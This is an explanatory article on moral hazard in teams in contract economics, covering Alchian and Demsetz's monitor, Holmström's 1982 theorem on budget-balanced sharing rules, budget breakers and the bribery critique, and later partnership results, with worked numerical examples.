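# Moral hazard in teams: paying for joint effort that nobody can observe

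## Shared output and hidden effort: the problem as it stood before 1982

Moral hazard in teams is the incentive problem that arises when several people produce something together, each privately decides how hard to work, and others can observe only the joint result. Anyone who works harder bears the whole burden of the extra effort but shares the benefit with everyone who has a claim on the result. In the economics of contracts, the central question about such teams is what kind of pay, if any, would lead self-interested members to put in the effort that is best for the group.

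The standard illustration comes from Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's 1972 article "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization". Two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the load at the end of the day, but nobody can tell from the weight how much each man lifted. Alchian and Demsetz reserved the term team production for work whose product is "not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource" (quoted in Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*).

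Suppose the load is worth 24 if both men work, 10 if only one does, and nothing if both shirk. Working costs a man 8 in the same money, and shirking costs nothing. The two own the business and split whatever the load earns. Economists call such owner-workers partners. A sharing rule is the function that sets what each partner receives at every level of output. The table gives each man's share minus his own cost, with the first man's figure first.

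| | Second man works | Second man shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First man works | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| First man shirks | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If everyone could observe effort, the best outcome would be for both men to work. This first best maximises output minus the total cost of effort, leaving 8, compared with 2 when one man works and 0 when neither does. But if his partner works, a man who shirks saves 8 in effort and loses only 7, because his share falls from 12 to 5. If his partner shirks, working would earn him 5 at an effort cost of 8. Shirking is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for him whatever the other does. Both men shirk and end up with nothing, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get if they both worked.

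Much of the later theory relies on a weaker notion, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no one gains by deviating alone. If the cost of working falls from 8 to 6, neither man has a dominant strategy, but there are two Nash equilibria. A man whose partner works now nets 6 by working and 5 by shirking, so both working is an equilibrium. A man whose partner shirks still loses 1 by working, so both shirking is also an equilibrium.

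The equal split also satisfies budget balance, because the payments add up to exactly the output, whether that is 24, 10 or 0. Partners who own everything they make and have no outsider to pay or draw on would seem to have to balance the budget.

### The monitor

Alchian and Demsetz proposed making effort visible by having one person specialise in watching the others. This monitor pays their wages, has the right to replace them, and keeps what is left. On the loading dock, a monitor who pays 9 to each man he sees working keeps 6 of the 24, so he gains if watching costs him less than 6. Keeping the remainder also gives him a reason to stay attentive without a monitor of his own, since he loses 18 if both men shirk while drawing their wages. Alchian and Demsetz argued that the classical capitalist firm is distinguished by having such a monitor, who is the one party common to all the contracts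 and owns the residual.

The monitor may not have to be the boss. *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) repeats an anecdote that McManus printed in 1975 and credited to the economist Steven Cheung. On a fast stretch of the Yangtze, gangs of men hauled boats upstream under an overseer with a whip. When an American passenger protested, the captain told her that nothing could be done, because the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. A story retold this many times is poor evidence about Chinese rivers, but workers who know that they will all shirk do have reason to employ someone to stop them. The story does not explain why an overseer on a plain wage would bother to watch. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the monitor has that incentive because he owns the residual.

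A bigger limitation, which Alchian and Demsetz recognised, is that a monitor can't solve the problem of hidden effort where monitoring costs too much. Dock workers are fairly easy to direct because their movements show what they are contributing, but a lawyer preparing a case may look equally busy whether thinking hard or not. Alchian and Demsetz expected to find small profit-sharing partnerships in such work, and these face the same problem as the loaders.

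### Teams that share a goal

In the same year Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published *Economic Theory of Teams*, which uses "team" in a quite different sense, to mean an organisation whose members have only common interests. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) cites this definition as an example of how loosely economists have used the term. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on the theory, places it midway between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and the theory of games, because the members want the same thing and hold the same beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information.

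Airline reservations were an early application. Two clerks sell seats on one flight from separate offices. Both want a full plane and no stranded passengers, but neither knows what the other has sold. They need to work out what to tell each other and what rule to follow between messages. Pay is not part of the problem because the clerks want only what the airline wants. For the same reason, two workers on the loading dock who shared their employer's goals would both work.

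Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, linked the two traditions by asking how the head of an organisation could get employees with goals of their own to behave like a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. When pay depends on what everyone does, the employees are playing a game, and Groves looked for pay rules that make the best joint plan a Nash equilibrium. Paying a wage only for the right decision would work, but the head would have to know what each employee did and should have done. Under profit sharing, where each employee gets a fixed salary plus a share of the total profit, the head needs to know far less, but one person's mistake lowers everyone's pay.

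Groves's main result concerns a conglomerate, a firm whose units depend on one another only through the head's decisions. Suppose two plants want the one spare machine, which would add 30 to profit at the first and 20 at the second. If each manager keeps his own plant's profit, the second can gain by claiming that the machine is worth 40 to him. Groves's rule instead gives each manager his own plant's profit plus the profit that the head expects at the other plants, given all the reports, minus a fixed charge. Before the charge, the second manager collects 20 if he exaggerates and gets the machine, but 30 if he tells the truth and it goes to the first plant. Each manager's pay now moves with the profit of the whole firm, which leads to honest reports and good decisions. The proof assumes that the plants' circumstances are statistically independent, so that no manager can learn about his own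 plant from news of another.

In a footnote, Groves set aside both of the loaders' problems. He did not require the budget to balance, since he saw no reason why the payments should add up to any particular fraction of the organisation's payoff. He also left the strength of motivation outside his method, noting that any positive profit share, however small, would work in his model. A manager with one per cent of the profit picks the better of two decisions because it takes no more effort than picking the worse one, but a loader with fifty per cent still shirks because lifting costs him 8.

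### One principal, one agent

Other economists in the 1970s did focus on costly effort, but they studied a single person supplying it. In their models, a principal, who owns or values the result, offers a contract to an agent. If the agent accepts, he chooses how much effort to make and bears its cost. Effort is a hidden action when the principal cannot observe it or cannot write it into a contract, and the second obstacle can be as serious as the first. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, observes that no court could enforce a promise to pay a barber $50 for an especially good haircut and $10 otherwise. Moral hazard, a term from insurance, is the incentive problem that results when a costly action is hidden and its benefit goes largely to others.

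Hidden action does no harm when one agent's effort fully determines output, because the principal can infer the effort from output and pay only when output is as high as it should be. The difficulty starts when luck also affects output. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, works through the case of an executive whose firm earns either 400 or nothing. The chance of earning 400 is 0.5 with low effort, which costs the executive nothing. High effort costs the executive 10 and raises that chance to 0.9. High effort is the first best, since it raises expected profit from 200 to 360. The executive could get 5 elsewhere, and both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoffs.

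A contract that brings about high effort has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires the executive to be at least as well off accepting the contract as refusing it, so expected pay must be at least 15, with 10 for the effort and 5 for the job forgone. The incentive constraint requires the executive to be at least as well off working as shirking. High effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so pay after success must exceed pay after failure by at least 10 divided by 0.4, or 25.

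The corporation can satisfy both by selling the executive the entire profit for a flat fee of 345. The executive is then left with 55 after a success and −345 after a failure, an average of 15, and works hard because the executive keeps every gain from effort. The corporation collects 345 for certain, as much as it could have kept if it could observe effort. A single risk-neutral agent who can bear the losses therefore reaches the first best by buying the whole output, and this result is the benchmark for everything that follows.

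Few executives can lose 345. Limited liability sets a floor on payments, usually zero. With a floor of zero, the cheapest contract that still induces high effort pays nothing after a failure and 25 after a success, so expected pay is 22.5. The executive keeps a rent, the part of expected pay that exceeds the cost of effort, of 12.5, compared with the 5 offered by the outside job, and the corporation is left with 337.5. In this example the floor only transfers money from the corporation to the executive, but it can also prevent effort that is worth more than it costs. If a success is worth 40 instead of 400, high effort adds 16 to expected profit and costs 10, but inducing it raises the corporation's expected wage bill from 5 to 22.5, so the corporation does better to pay 5 and accept low effort.

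Risk aversion, a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average, spoils the sale in a different way. A risk-averse buyer of the whole profit takes on all of its luck and will pay less for it. A flat wage would spare the agent the risk and remove the reason to work. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out the best compromise. He maximised the principal's expected utility subject to the two constraints, replacing the incentive constraint with the condition that a slight change in effort brings the agent no gain. For a risk-neutral principal the solution is

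1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a)

where s(x) is the agent's pay at output x, U′ the agent's marginal utility of money, f(x, a) the probability density of output x under effort a, and fₐ the change in that density as effort rises. The numbers λ and μ measure how tightly the participation and incentive constraints bind. If μ were zero, pay would be flat. Holmström proved that it is positive, so pay rises above the flat level at outputs that more effort would have made likelier and drops below it at outputs that more effort would have made rarer.

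His example is a repairman whose effort a equals the average time before a machine breaks down. The machine earns 1 per unit of time, and the repairman's utility is twice the square root of pay, minus a². Joint welfare gives his utility a weight λ of ½. If the principal could observe effort, the best contract would pay a flat ¼, and effort would be 1. When the principal sees only the running time x, the best contract pays (¼ + x/2)², and effort falls to ½. Joint welfare drops from 12/16 to 9/16.

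The parties can recover some of that loss if they can observe something besides output. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman does not control, and an inspection shows which part broke. Holmström found that, for the same running time, the repairman should then get more when the part outside his control was at fault. In general, a second signal y can make both parties better off if and only if it is informative, meaning that the joint density f(x, y; a) of output x and signal y, given effort a, cannot be written as g(x, y)h(x, a). When it can, output already carries all the evidence about effort, and tying pay to y would only add risk.

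One odd consequence of this principle is that a better result can earn lower pay. In another of Rasmusen's cases, a Broadway show brings in 500 or loses 100 if its producer is honest, and brings in 100 or loses 100 if the producer embezzles. Only embezzlement can produce a revenue of 100, so the best contract pays the producer less for that result than for a loss.

Holmström's condition establishes that a free signal has some value, however noisy it is, but not that this value would cover the cost of collecting the signal. The proof also assumes that checking slight changes in effort is enough. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) later set out to do without that assumption in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring gains nothing when the agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses, or when the payoff leaves no doubt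 about what the agent did.

### Several agents, one output

Neither exemption covers the two men at the truck. They are risk-neutral and luck does not affect the load, yet they still shirk. A load worth 10 shows that one of them shirked, but not which one. Nor can the owner of the truck sell the whole output to each of them. When one man already works, the other's effort adds 14 to the value of the load and costs him 8. He would make the effort if he had bought the entire load, because he would collect all 14, but a partner on equal shares collects only 7. Giving each man the full 14 would take 28, but the load would gain only 14.

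By the end of the 1970s, economists knew how to pay one agent for hidden effort and how to get honest reports from many. It was still unclear whether partners who divide all their output could find a sharing rule that leads each of them to work efficiently. Holmström took up that question in 1982 and concluded, as Rasmusen (1987) summarises it, that no contract allocating all of the output to the team's members can do this.

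## 1982: Why no division of the full output makes every partner work efficiently

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) begins with a partnership whose output x depends only on the partners' efforts. Each of two or more partners chooses an effort aᵢ, which can be any amount from zero up. Output rises smoothly with every partner's effort, without increasing returns. Effort costs partner i vᵢ(aᵢ), which rises smoothly at a rate that never falls. Each partner cares only about his pay minus this cost, so an extra unit of money is worth the same to him however much he already has. Everyone can see the output but not anyone else's effort.

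Because nobody can observe effort, partner i's pay, sᵢ(x), can depend only on output x. The sharing rule must balance the budget, meaning that the partners' pay adds up to x, but it may include fines of any size as long as the money goes to another partner. Holmström proved that if the first best requires some work from everyone, no balanced sharing rule makes the first-best efforts a Nash equilibrium.

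Suppose two partners produce an output of a₁ + a₂, and an effort of a costs a partner a²/2. The marginal product of effort is always 1 and its marginal cost is a, so in the first best both partners choose an effort of 1. Output is then 2, effort costs ½ each, and the surplus is 1. If they split the output equally, each keeps only half of what he adds and stops at an effort of ½. Output falls to 1, effort costs ⅛ each, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

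### The proof

A partner adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it earns him, so sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). In the first best, he adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it adds to the team's output, so ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). Both conditions can hold only if his marginal share, sᵢ′(x), is 1, meaning that he keeps all the output he adds. For all n partners to meet both conditions, their marginal shares must add up to n. But if the payments add up to x at every output, the marginal shares add up to 1.

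In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, Border (2004) calls this short argument a "Fake Proof". The argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output near the first best, but the partners need not choose such a rule. Suppose they split the output equally when it is 2 or more, but give all of it to the first partner when it is less. The second partner works, because he would lose all his pay if he slacked even slightly. But the first partner can raise his pay from 1 to nearly 2 by slacking slightly.

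Every balanced rule with a jump has a flaw of this sort, because the partners cannot tell who caused a shortfall. Suppose output in the example is 1.9 instead of 2. Either partner could have caused that alone by working at 0.9, which would have saved him 0.095 in effort. To deter both of them, each partner's pay must be at least 0.095 lower at an output of 1.9 than at 2, so their total pay must be at least 0.19 lower. But output is only 0.1 lower, so partners who share all of it lose only 0.1 between them.

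Border's full proof applies the same reasoning to any number of partners:

1. Suppose that some balanced rule does make the first-best efforts a* an equilibrium, with output x*. Choose a small shortfall ε. Since output varies continuously with effort, each partner j has a lower effort aⱼ(ε) that would by itself reduce output to x* − ε.
2. In equilibrium no partner gains by doing this, so each must lose at least as much pay as he would save in effort: sⱼ(x*) − sⱼ(x* − ε) ≥ vⱼ(aⱼ*) − vⱼ(aⱼ(ε)).
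3. Add these conditions up over all the partners. By budget balance the left-hand sides come to exactly ε, so ε must be at least as large as all the possible savings combined.
4. At the first best, the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to output. Each partner's saving is therefore ε minus an error that shrinks faster than ε, and the savings add up to almost nε. Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero leaves 1 ≥ n, which is false for two or more partners.

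The argument doesn't use the slope of the sharing rule, so it also applies to rules with jumps. It does require that partners can adjust their effort by small amounts. The two loaders in the earlier example could only work or shirk, and when working cost 6, both working was an equilibrium under equal shares. If one man shirked, the load's value fell by 14, enough to cut each man's pay by the 6 he would save by shirking. When working cost 8, the two cuts would have had to total 16, so no division of the money could have kept both men working.

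The proof also works only if the partners value money linearly. Iwata notes in *Team production and constant share* that a threat to fine one partner at random can bring about efficient effort if the partners are sufficiently averse to risk.

### How much the partners lose

In the example, no balanced rule can come closer to the first best than equal shares do, though Holmström's theorem alone does not establish this. Iwata proved that any efforts a balanced rule can support are also an equilibrium under constant shares, meaning fixed percentages of output. A partner with a constant share θ works at effort θ, so the two efforts add up to 1, and the surplus is 1 − (θ² + (1 − θ)²)/2. The surplus peaks at 0.75 when the shares are equal. A 70 to 30 split yields 0.71, and giving everything to one partner yields 0.5.

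Larger partnerships fall much further short of the first-best surplus, which is n/2 with n partners and the same costs. Under equal shares, each partner exerts effort 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however many people join, and the surplus is 1 − 1/(2n).

| Partners | First-best surplus | Surplus under equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.995 |

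A 1988 bonus plan at Du Pont illustrates the incentives in a very large group. It tied the bonuses of some 20,000 employees in the company's fibres division to the division's profit, according to 鵜野 (2024), *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisation"), a review of the debate that followed Holmström's article. Jean Tanner, a marketing specialist in the division, told the *Wall Street Journal* that she would consider trimming her advertising budget. If she saved $10,000 and half of it went into the bonus pool, her own bonus would rise by 25 cents. Yet she said she now checked expenses three or four times, where before she might have checked them twice at most. Either 25 cents was enough to motivate her, or she had reasons that the model leaves out.

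### Letting an outsider break the budget

The theorem fails if the partners can receive less than the full output. Suppose a contract pays each of the two partners 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. A partner who expects the other to work at 1 nets ½ by doing the same. Any lower effort earns him nothing, and any higher effort costs more without raising his pay. Both working at 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so is both doing nothing.

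Each partner needs a payment larger than the cost of his first-best effort, and the payments together must not exceed the first-best output. Such payments always exist, because the first-best output is greater than the total cost of producing it. This holds for any number of partners. For example, a hundred partners with the same costs would all choose an effort of 1 if each received 1 for a total output of 100 and nothing for less.

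This group penalty wastes nothing as long as everyone works, because the partners then receive the whole output. But suppose they have agreed to destroy the output if it is below 2, and they produce 1.9. Their effort is already spent, so both would now rather divide the 1.9 than throw it away. Each can foresee this, so the threat deters nobody and they are back to dividing the full output. In game theory terms, the equilibrium in which everyone works is not subgame perfect, meaning that it depends on a threat nobody would want to carry out.

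Holmström's solution was to promise the forfeited output to an outsider, who becomes the budget breaker. The outsider does not want to renegotiate at an output of 1.9, because the contract gives him all of it. He must not supply any effort himself, because he would then be another partner whose effort is hidden, and he would gain when the team fell short.

Holmström saw this as a new explanation for firms with outside owners. Alchian and Demsetz's owner has to watch individual workers, whereas Holmström's only has to see the total output and enforce the contract. Holmström concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output among their workers. As Fleckinger and colleagues point out, the monitoring explanation has trouble accounting for why so many corporations belong to shareholders who know little about what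 goes on inside them. Such shareholders can still act as budget breakers, since that role doesn't require them to observe individual workers.

The penalty can also grow with the shortfall. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a page of notes on his later essay "The Firm as a Subeconomy", gives a rule that makes every partner bear the full shortfall. In the example, each partner still receives 1 when output is 2. When output is 1.9, each receives 0.9 and the outsider keeps 0.1. Each partner therefore has the marginal share of 1 that the short proof requires.

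The outsider has in effect sold the entire output to both partners at once, charging each a fee of 1. At an output of 2, he receives the output plus 2 in fees and pays each partner 2, so he breaks even. If output is zero, each partner owes him 1 and may not have the money, the same weakness as in the earlier example of the sale to the executive. 鵜野 raises this objection to a related scheme in which the partners post bonds in advance.

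### When luck also affects output

Holmström also extended group penalties to teams whose output depends partly on luck, by attaching the penalty to results that are strong evidence of shirking. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives a simple case with a single agent. Output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. An agent who makes the efficient effort can never produce less than that effort, so a lower output proves that he slacked. The principal can punish it severely without putting a diligent agent at risk.

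The same reasoning applies to the two partners if this kind of luck is added to their joint output. When both work at 1, output is always at least 2. Suppose each takes half the output and pays the outsider a fine of ½ if output is below 2. A partner who cuts his effort to 0.9 saves 0.095. He loses 0.05 from his share and runs a 10 per cent risk of the fine, which costs him another 0.05 on average. In total he loses more than he saves, and if both partners work at 1, they never pay the fine.

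Suppose, more realistically, that luck follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Any output can then occur when both partners work, so they will sometimes be fined despite doing nothing wrong. If each partner gets half the output and is fined whenever output falls below 1, the fine must be about 4.6 to keep both at the efficient effort. Each then pays about 0.11 in fines on average.

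Lowering the threshold to zero makes a fine much better evidence of shirking, and the average payment drops to about 0.06. But the fine itself has to rise to about 1,870, for partners whose share of the output is normally about 1. In theory the partners can make the average payment as small as they like, but the fines would bankrupt them long before that. 鵜野 notes that a penalty can work for any size of team without ever taking more than the partners' pay only when luck doesn't affect output.

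Better information can reduce the need for such fines. If an employer can measure each agent's result separately, one agent's result may help to show how hard another worked. In his article, Holmström also asked when pay should depend on such comparisons, a practice known as relative performance evaluation. He concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing agents is useful only for the information it provides.

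A model that Fleckinger and colleagues use makes this precise. Suppose two salespeople each have a 50 per cent chance of meeting a target if they work and a 25 per cent chance if they shirk. Working costs each of them 1, and the employer cannot fine anyone. A bonus of 4 for meeting the target is just enough to make them work, and costs the employer an average of 2 per person. The employer could instead pay a salesperson only for succeeding while the other fails. If their results are independent, each has a 25 per cent chance of winning this contest when both work. The bonus must then be 8 to make them work, so the average cost per person is still 2 and the employer saves nothing.

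Now suppose that both salespeople face the same market, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If this makes each of them 5 percentage points less likely to succeed alone, whether or not he works, a bonus of 8 is still just enough to motivate him, but the employer pays it only 20 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 1.6. A lone success is now better evidence of effort, because a good market would probably have helped the other salesperson too. If one tended to succeed when the other failed, the employer would do better to reward them only when both succeed.

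An average of other agents' results can sometimes provide all the useful information. But using such comparisons to set pay can cause problems when agents decide more than how hard to work. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or encourage collusion. He also advises against removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, since that would distort their investment decisions. Partners who produce only a joint output have no individual results to compare, so the 1982 article's remedy for them is still the outsider.

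### The outsider's interest in failure

The outsider's claim on the forfeited output gives him a reason to enforce the penalty, but also a reason to cause the shortfall. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) based their objection on this in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. In the two-partner example, the outsider gets nothing if output reaches 2. Suppose he secretly promises one partner 1.01 if output ends up just below that. The partner reduces his effort to 0.99, and output is 1.99. The official contract now owes the partners nothing, so the outsider collects all 1.99, pays the bribe and keeps 0.98. The bribed partner is slightly better off than if he had refused, and his colleague is paid nothing for his work.

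A partner who expects this has no reason to work, so the efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Giving the outsider a stake in success doesn't solve the problem. If the contract pays each partner 0.6, the outsider keeps 0.8 when output is 2, but he can get 1.38 by bribing one partner with 0.61. He gains roughly the pay he no longer owes the other partner, which must be more than ½ for that partner to work in the first place. In a larger team he avoids paying everyone except the person he bribes, so his incentive to bribe grows with the number of partners.

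The gentler penalty can be abused in the same way. If one partner stops working, output is 1 and the outsider collects 1. The idle partner loses 1 in pay but saves ½ in effort, so both gain if the outsider pays that partner a bribe between ½ and 1. 鵜野 explains that hiring a second outsider to guard against the first does not solve the problem, because somebody must still gain when the enlarged group fails.

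Eswaran and Kotwal offered this as a reason firms rely much more on supervision than on budget breaking, even though a contract that gets people to work unwatched would save the cost of supervisors.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that the outsider can be paid in a way that removes the temptation. 鵜野 sets out three versions of this reply. If the partners can see the output, they can infer from a shortfall that someone has cheated, since luck plays no part. They can dismiss the outsider, and the contract can send the forfeited output to a charity instead of to him. Competition could have a similar effect, because rivals willing to work for nothing would replace an outsider who made money from the job. If only the outsider can see the output, the partners can pay him a fixed fee. With a fee of 0.2 and 0.9 for each partner, he earns the same at an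 output of 1.99 as at 2 and has no reason to bribe anyone.

Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller defended Eswaran and Kotwal in 1992, and 鵜野 largely follows their case. They argued that workers with the power to dismiss the owner could also take back the forfeited output, which would bring back the renegotiation the owner was there to prevent. In Alchian and Demsetz's firm, only the owner has the power of dismissal. When output also depends on luck, workers can't tell whether a machine broke down through wear or because the owner arranged it, and they may not even know whether they met the target. At Du Pont, a union representative asked how employees could check that the division had reached its profit goal, when managers could move profits between years within the accounting rules.

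Hammond and Miller were also unconvinced by the charity and the market for outsiders. A charity that receives the forfeited output gains from failure too, and could offer the bribe itself. A concern for reputation won't restrain a director in the last year before retirement. Workers who expect to be cheated that year would replace the director before it begins, which makes the previous year the last one, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year. This argument depends on everyone knowing when the relationship will end, so it is a weaker objection where nobody does.

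Hammond and Miller pointed out a more basic problem with the fixed fee. An outsider who is paid the same whatever happens has little reason to check the output carefully or enforce the penalty. If output is 1.9, the two partners can offer him a small sum to let them divide it, and he loses nothing by accepting. An outsider who keeps the forfeited output would refuse, but he would also profit from bribing a partner to shirk.

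Gaynor (1992), in *More on moral hazard in organizations*, maintained that the theoretical point still held and that a scheme like Holmström's was feasible despite the outsider's incentive to cheat. But he added that actual pay rarely combines a bonus for reaching a target with a penalty for missing it, and that pay that rises in proportion to results is far more common. 鵜野, by contrast, regards a fixed wage plus a group bonus as a familiar example of the scheme and cites the Du Pont plan. That plan withheld the bonus if profit was below 80 per cent of the target, but above the target the bonus grew with profit, so someone in Tanner's position gained 25 cents for saving the company $10,000.

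## 1987 to 1998: Partnerships that share everything and still get close to efficiency

Between 1987 and 1998, several economists found ways around Holmström's theorem, which seems to require partners who want first-best effort to bring in an outsider. In these solutions, the partners' payments always add up to the output. Each result drops one of the theorem's assumptions. The partners may dislike risk, they may have only a few effort levels to choose from, their efforts may be useful only in combination, one of them may choose his effort at random, or luck may affect the output.

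### Risk-averse partners and a lottery

A balanced rule cannot take money from all the partners at once, because whatever one loses another must receive. It can still make all of them worse off if they dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, used this fact to design contracts that reach the first best without an outsider. The partners share the output as agreed if it reaches the first-best level, and hold a lottery for it if it falls short.

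Under the "scapegoat" contract, one partner picked at random gets nothing and may also have to pay a fine, while the others divide the output and the fine. Under the "massacre" contract, this happens to every partner but one, who takes everything. Production involves no luck, so the partners never have to hold the lottery if they all work.

With two partners the contracts are identical, so an example needs three. Suppose they produce a₁ + a₂ + a₃, and effort again costs a²/2. Each partner values pay of s at 3.3(1 − e^(−s/2)), so each extra unit of money matters less to him than the one before. In the first best, each partner works at 1 and receives 1, for a payoff of 0.80 after the cost of his effort. Nobody has money to pay a fine. The table shows the most that one partner can get by slacking while the other two work at 1.

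| Rule after a shortfall | His best effort | What he receives | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.37 | 0.79 for certain | 1.01 |
| Scapegoat | 0.31 | 1.15 with probability 2/3, otherwise nothing | 0.92 |
| Massacre | 0.18 | 2.18 with probability 1/3, otherwise nothing | 0.71 |

Of the three rules, only the massacre makes first-best effort a Nash equilibrium, because only it leaves the slacker with less than 0.80. The scapegoat lottery is too mild, because a slacker has two chances in three of earning more than he would by working. The lottery would deter him if each partner could also pay a fine of about 0.4.

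In general, suppose that n identical partners can each pay up to w of their own money, and that u is the value they put on pay. The massacre contract supports the first-best effort a* if, for every lower effort a,

u(x*/n) − v(a*) ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · u(−w) + (1/n) · u(x + (n − 1)w) − v(a)

where x* is the first-best output and x is the output when one partner chooses a and the others work at a*. The left side is the payoff from working, and the right side is the average payoff from shirking.

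Rasmusen proved that if any balanced contract can support the first best, the massacre contract can. Contracts that treat identical partners alike all give a slacker the same average pay, x/n, for the same effort. His pay cannot fall below −w or rise above x + (n − 1)w, which he receives only when everyone else pays the full fine. The massacre contract pays only these two amounts, so it is the riskiest lottery with that average and the one that a risk-averse partner likes least. Under any other contract, a slacker could also adjust his effort to suit the milder lottery, which makes slacking even more attractive.

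Partners can reach the first best in this way if they can pay large enough fines or are risk-averse enough. The massacre in the example needs no fine, but partners a tenth as risk-averse would each have to be able to lose about 1.4, which is more than they earn by working. Risk-neutral partners care only about their average pay, so no lottery of this kind deters them from shirking.

The threat has the same weakness as a promise to destroy the output. After a shortfall but before the draw, all the partners would rather split what they have. Rasmusen suggested making the draw automatic and immediate, because whoever wins will refuse to reopen the contract. Alternatively, the partners could hold the draw after choosing their efforts but before learning the output. Anyone who objected then would reveal that he had shirked, because if everyone has worked, the punishment will never be carried out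 and the draw harms nobody. The scheme also doesn't need an outsider who would profit from failure.

Luck in production is a bigger problem. If output sometimes falls short even though everyone has worked, the massacre contract punishes more innocent partners than the scapegoat contract does, and Rasmusen accepted that the massacre contract might then lose its advantage.

### Working out who could have shirked

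Lotteries don't help risk-neutral partners, but the partners can sometimes learn something from their output. Legros and Matthews (1992), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, found the exact condition under which a partnership can reach the first best when luck plays no part in production.

Take an output x, below the first-best output x*, that any one of the partners could have caused by slacking alone. Let cᵢ(x) be the cost of the cheapest effort with which partner i could have caused it. Shahidi (2019), in *Contract Theory*, a set of slides on the result, gives a condition that amounts to the following: a balanced rule can support the first best if and only if, for every such output,

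Σᵢ [vᵢ(aᵢ*) − cᵢ(x)] ≤ x* − x

The left side adds up what each partner would save by being the one who caused the shortfall. The right side is the shortfall itself, which is the most pay the partners can lose in total. Holmström proved his theorem by using the same comparison to show that a smooth partnership must fail. Legros and Matthews showed that a partnership that passes the test always has a rule that works.

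Under such a rule, if every partner could have caused the shortfall, each loses at least as much pay as he would have saved in effort. The condition ensures that the shortfall is large enough for this. If at least one partner could not have caused it, the others pay fines to him. The fines don't tempt him to shirk, because his shirking alone could not lead to that output. The partners therefore need to identify only someone who must be innocent, not the culprit. Outputs above x* cause no difficulty, since no partner would find the extra effort worthwhile even if he received all the output it added.

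A small difference in output can be enough to identify the shirker, as the two loaders show. When working cost 8, no division of the money kept both men working, because the load was worth 10 whichever of them shirked. Suppose instead that it is worth 10 if the second man shirks and 9 if the first man does. They can split the money equally if the load is worth 24, give it all to the first man if it is worth 10, and give it all to the second if it is worth 9. Each man then loses 12 by shirking and saves only 8, so it is an equilibrium for both to work.

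When partners have a finite number of efforts to choose from, two different efforts produce exactly the same output only by coincidence. Legros (1989) proved in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the article, that any finite partnership without an efficient rule is arbitrarily close to others that have one. Efficiency is therefore the normal case in theory, but the proof treats a difference of 0.001 in the value of the load as just as informative as a difference of 1. Real partners would need scales that accurate and would have to know in advance exactly what the load weighs when each of them shirks.

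Legros also used this reasoning to explain why Holmström's outsider is useful. A manager whose own actions cannot cause a shortfall is always innocent, and so can always receive the fines. Legros suggested that if a partnership needs some coordination anyway, the partners could take turns as manager.

Efficiency is also possible when output requires the partners' efforts in fixed proportions, as when a two-man saw cuts no faster than the slower man pulls. Suppose output equals the smaller of two efforts, and an effort of a costs the partner a²/2. In the first best, both partners work at ½, which gives an output of ½ and a surplus of ¼. Equal shares can sustain these efforts. A partner who drops to 0.4 loses 0.05 in pay and saves only 0.045 in effort costs, and one who works harder than ½ adds nothing to output.

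Holmström's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that each partner's effort raises output smoothly. In this partnership, extra effort by one partner is worthless unless the other matches it. At the first best, a partner who cuts effort slightly saves effort costs worth only half of the output lost. However, the partners can also settle at any lower common effort, even zero, since neither gains by working harder than the other.

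### A partner who sometimes shirks

The usual example, with an output of a₁ + a₂ and an effort cost of a²/2 for each partner, fails the test, and no balanced rule can raise its surplus above 0.75 if each partner chooses a definite effort. Legros showed that partners who choose some of their efforts at random can get as close as they like to the full surplus of 1.

Legros and Matthews later extended the result to a large class of partnerships, with schemes in which only one partner ever chooses an inefficient level of effort. In a simple version for the two partners, whom Legros calls Mr. 1 and Ms. 2, she always exerts effort 1. He exerts effort 1 with probability 0.95 and none with probability 0.05, and she cannot tell which. If output x is at least 1, he receives (x − 1)²/2 and she receives the rest. If output is below 1, he receives all of it and she also pays him a fine.

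His occasional idleness serves as a random check on her effort. When he does nothing, the whole output is hers, so an output below 1 proves that she slacked. If he always worked at 1, output would not fall below 1 even if she did nothing, and any shortfall could just as well be his fault.

His pay gives him no reason to depart from the plan. As long as she works at 1, output exceeds 1 by the amount of his effort, so he receives a₁²/2, which equals his cost whether he shirks, works at 1 or overworks. She can pay him a fixed fee in advance to make joining worthwhile.

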